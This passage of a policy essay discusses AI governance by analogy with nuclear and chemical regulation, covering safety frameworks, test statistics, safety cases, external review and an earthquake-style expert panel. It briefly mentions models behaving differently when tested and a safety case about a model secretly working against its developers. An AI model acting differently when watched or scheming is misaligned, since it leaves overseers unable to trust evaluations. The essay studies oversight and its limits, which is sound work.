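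The nuclear comparison has attracted more criticism. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use it. Critics point out that software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies lead AI development, progress is much faster, and people disagree about the danger. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it shows which policies won't transfer. Much of this literature is about weapons and treaties, but *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) compares a reactor meltdown with AI systems taking control from people. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers assess risks before large training runs, as nuclear operators do before building a plant. Under this proposal, developers might eventually need approval too.

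Practical differences between AI and fields such as chemicals and nuclear power matter most when choosing between a default and a tailored analysis. A chemical stays the same while toxicologists study it for two years, and a reactor design may last for decades, but AI developers replace their models within months. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) adds that nuclear and pandemic authorities built trust over decades of practice, while AI institutions have to be ready before the kinds of accidents that institutions usually learn from.

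AI models may also behave differently when tested, which undermines statistical conclusions drawn from the tests. A developer that sees no dangerous behaviour in 59 randomly chosen tests can be 95% confident that it occurs in less than 5% of cases, but only if the model behaves the same way in ordinary use. Adversaries also search for the cases that the tests missed. A filter that blocks 95% of attack methods may therefore fail against anyone who keeps trying, even though surviving 95% of simulated accidents is a meaningful result for a reactor.

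Unlike chemical and reactor companies, AI developers mostly write their own defaults and decide when to make exceptions. The numbers used for chemicals and reactors therefore don't transfer well to AI, but the lessons about burdens of proof and outside checks apply even more strongly when a company is judging itself.

### The charge of unjustified confidence

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined five developers' frameworks, published between December 2023 and March 2025, and found that none stated how much risk the company would accept or made provision for estimating how likely the dangers were. The frameworks also relied on tests without adequately accounting for the chance that a test would miss a dangerous ability. Collman and colleagues think companies avoid honest estimates because the numbers might alarm investors and governments.

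A calculation shows why missed abilities matter. Suppose there is an even chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and the tests miss 20% of models that have crossed it and wrongly flag 5% of those that haven't. After the model passes, the chance that it has crossed the threshold is

(0.5 × 0.20) ÷ (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.17

or 17%, about twice the 8% at which the $20 million safeguard pays. To bring the chance below 8%, the tests would have to miss no more than about 8% of dangerous models. Nobody can measure that rate directly without a collection of models already known to be dangerous.

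Some of the criticism is out of date, since OpenAI's later framework treats test results as a lower bound on ability and Anthropic has since published some numerical estimates. But the central complaint still holds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, found that companies' thresholds remained largely qualitative or based on capabilities. Companies could fairly reply that a made-up probability would look more reliable than it is. Collman and colleagues prefer a guess that others can criticise. The break-even rule supports them, because even a rough figure can show that a safeguard is clearly worth its cost.

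Critics have also questioned safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say that AI researchers have borrowed the name but often build the argument only when a model is ready for release. They argue that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout the design, and that a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. An argument written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision the company has already made. AI developers can reply that nobody yet knows how to design a large model to be safe in the way engineers design an engine. That explains why developers rely on late tests, but it also makes trusting those tests less reasonable.

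### Practices that carry over, and their weaknesses

Developers could start by listing their defaults and giving a reason for each. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) would let a developer leave out a known risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or doesn't apply, and would require a written justification. Mengesha proposes a registry in which companies and public agencies file what they would do in a given emergency. But any list covers only what somebody has thought of. Anthropic's March 2025 policy left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because the company didn't yet understand the risk well enough. A developer therefore also needs a default for risks that don't have a threshold yet.

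A written standard for departing from a default would set how strong the evidence must be before a developer drops a safeguard. The standard could combine a probability, such as the 8% above, with a requirement for at least one trial with real users. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the level of acceptable risk and that developers should publish their own until regulators do. EPA refused to write detailed criteria for using its defaults, and a standard that names particular AI tests could be obsolete within months. It would last longer if it named the question to be answered with evidence, though this leaves more to judgement.

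Independent review would make both defaults and tailored analyses more credible. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of an argument that a model couldn't secretly work against its developers. It recommends that the developer itself write the argument, list its known weaknesses, and explain why the test results should hold in real use. But reviewers see only what the company gives them, and may have only days to assess months of work. The audits proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would cover general-purpose systems less than a year behind the best, including capable models below a compute threshold.

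Provisional safeguards also need a review date. OpenAI's precaution in biology was still in place after more than a year, and with a review date the company would have had to say what evidence it was waiting for. But a safeguard could lapse on that date because staff are busy or the company wants it to. It should therefore stay in place if nobody completes the review, which gives a company that wants to remove it a reason to complete one.

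Developers should also record the full range of expert opinion and the reasons behind it. A single conclusion such as "below the threshold" doesn't show whether the experts were nearly unanimous or almost evenly split. But a published range lets each side quote the end it prefers. The earthquake procedure partly addresses this by having experts explain their estimates to one another.

### An earthquake-style panel for one AI threshold

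In 2026, experts disagreed about whether AI had already doubled the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. The procedure for earthquake risk could be adapted to that question as follows:

1. A public body appoints a small team to run the study and five evaluators with no financial interest in Anthropic. It publishes the grounds for removing an evaluator in advance.
2. The team fixes the wording. For example, by what factor did AI speed up the growth of effective compute in the first half of 2026, compared with what Anthropic would have achieved without significant help from AI?
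3. Anthropic's engineers explain the company's records in confidence. One advocate argues that the factor is below two, and another argues that it is above.
4. Each evaluator gives a range and a probability that the factor is at least two. The team questions everyone, including those with low estimates.
5. The evaluators revise their answers and say what they think other informed researchers would conclude. The team publishes the combined result, the individual ranges and the reasons.

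Suppose the five probabilities are 10%, 20%, 35%, 50% and 80%. The mean is 39% and the median is 35%. If stronger safeguards apply above 10%, either figure triggers them. If they apply above 37%, only the mean does, so the team has to choose how to combine the answers before it sees them.

The panel should also estimate how long its conclusion will last. If it puts the factor at 1.8 and expects a rise of 0.1 a month, its conclusion will hold for about two months. The big earthquake study took more than three years, so an AI panel would need permanent members and a prepared procedure to finish in weeks, and even then it might be too slow. It would also be hard to find evaluators who understand the work and have no ties to the company or its rivals.

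Confidential records are another obstacle, because outsiders couldn't fully check the panel's reasoning. Anthropic might also refuse to share the records with the panel, and the evaluators would then have to give wider ranges. If most of them thought the factor was somewhat below two, wider ranges would raise the probability they gave to its being above two. With a cutoff as low as 10%, withholding evidence would then make the stronger safeguards more likely to apply.
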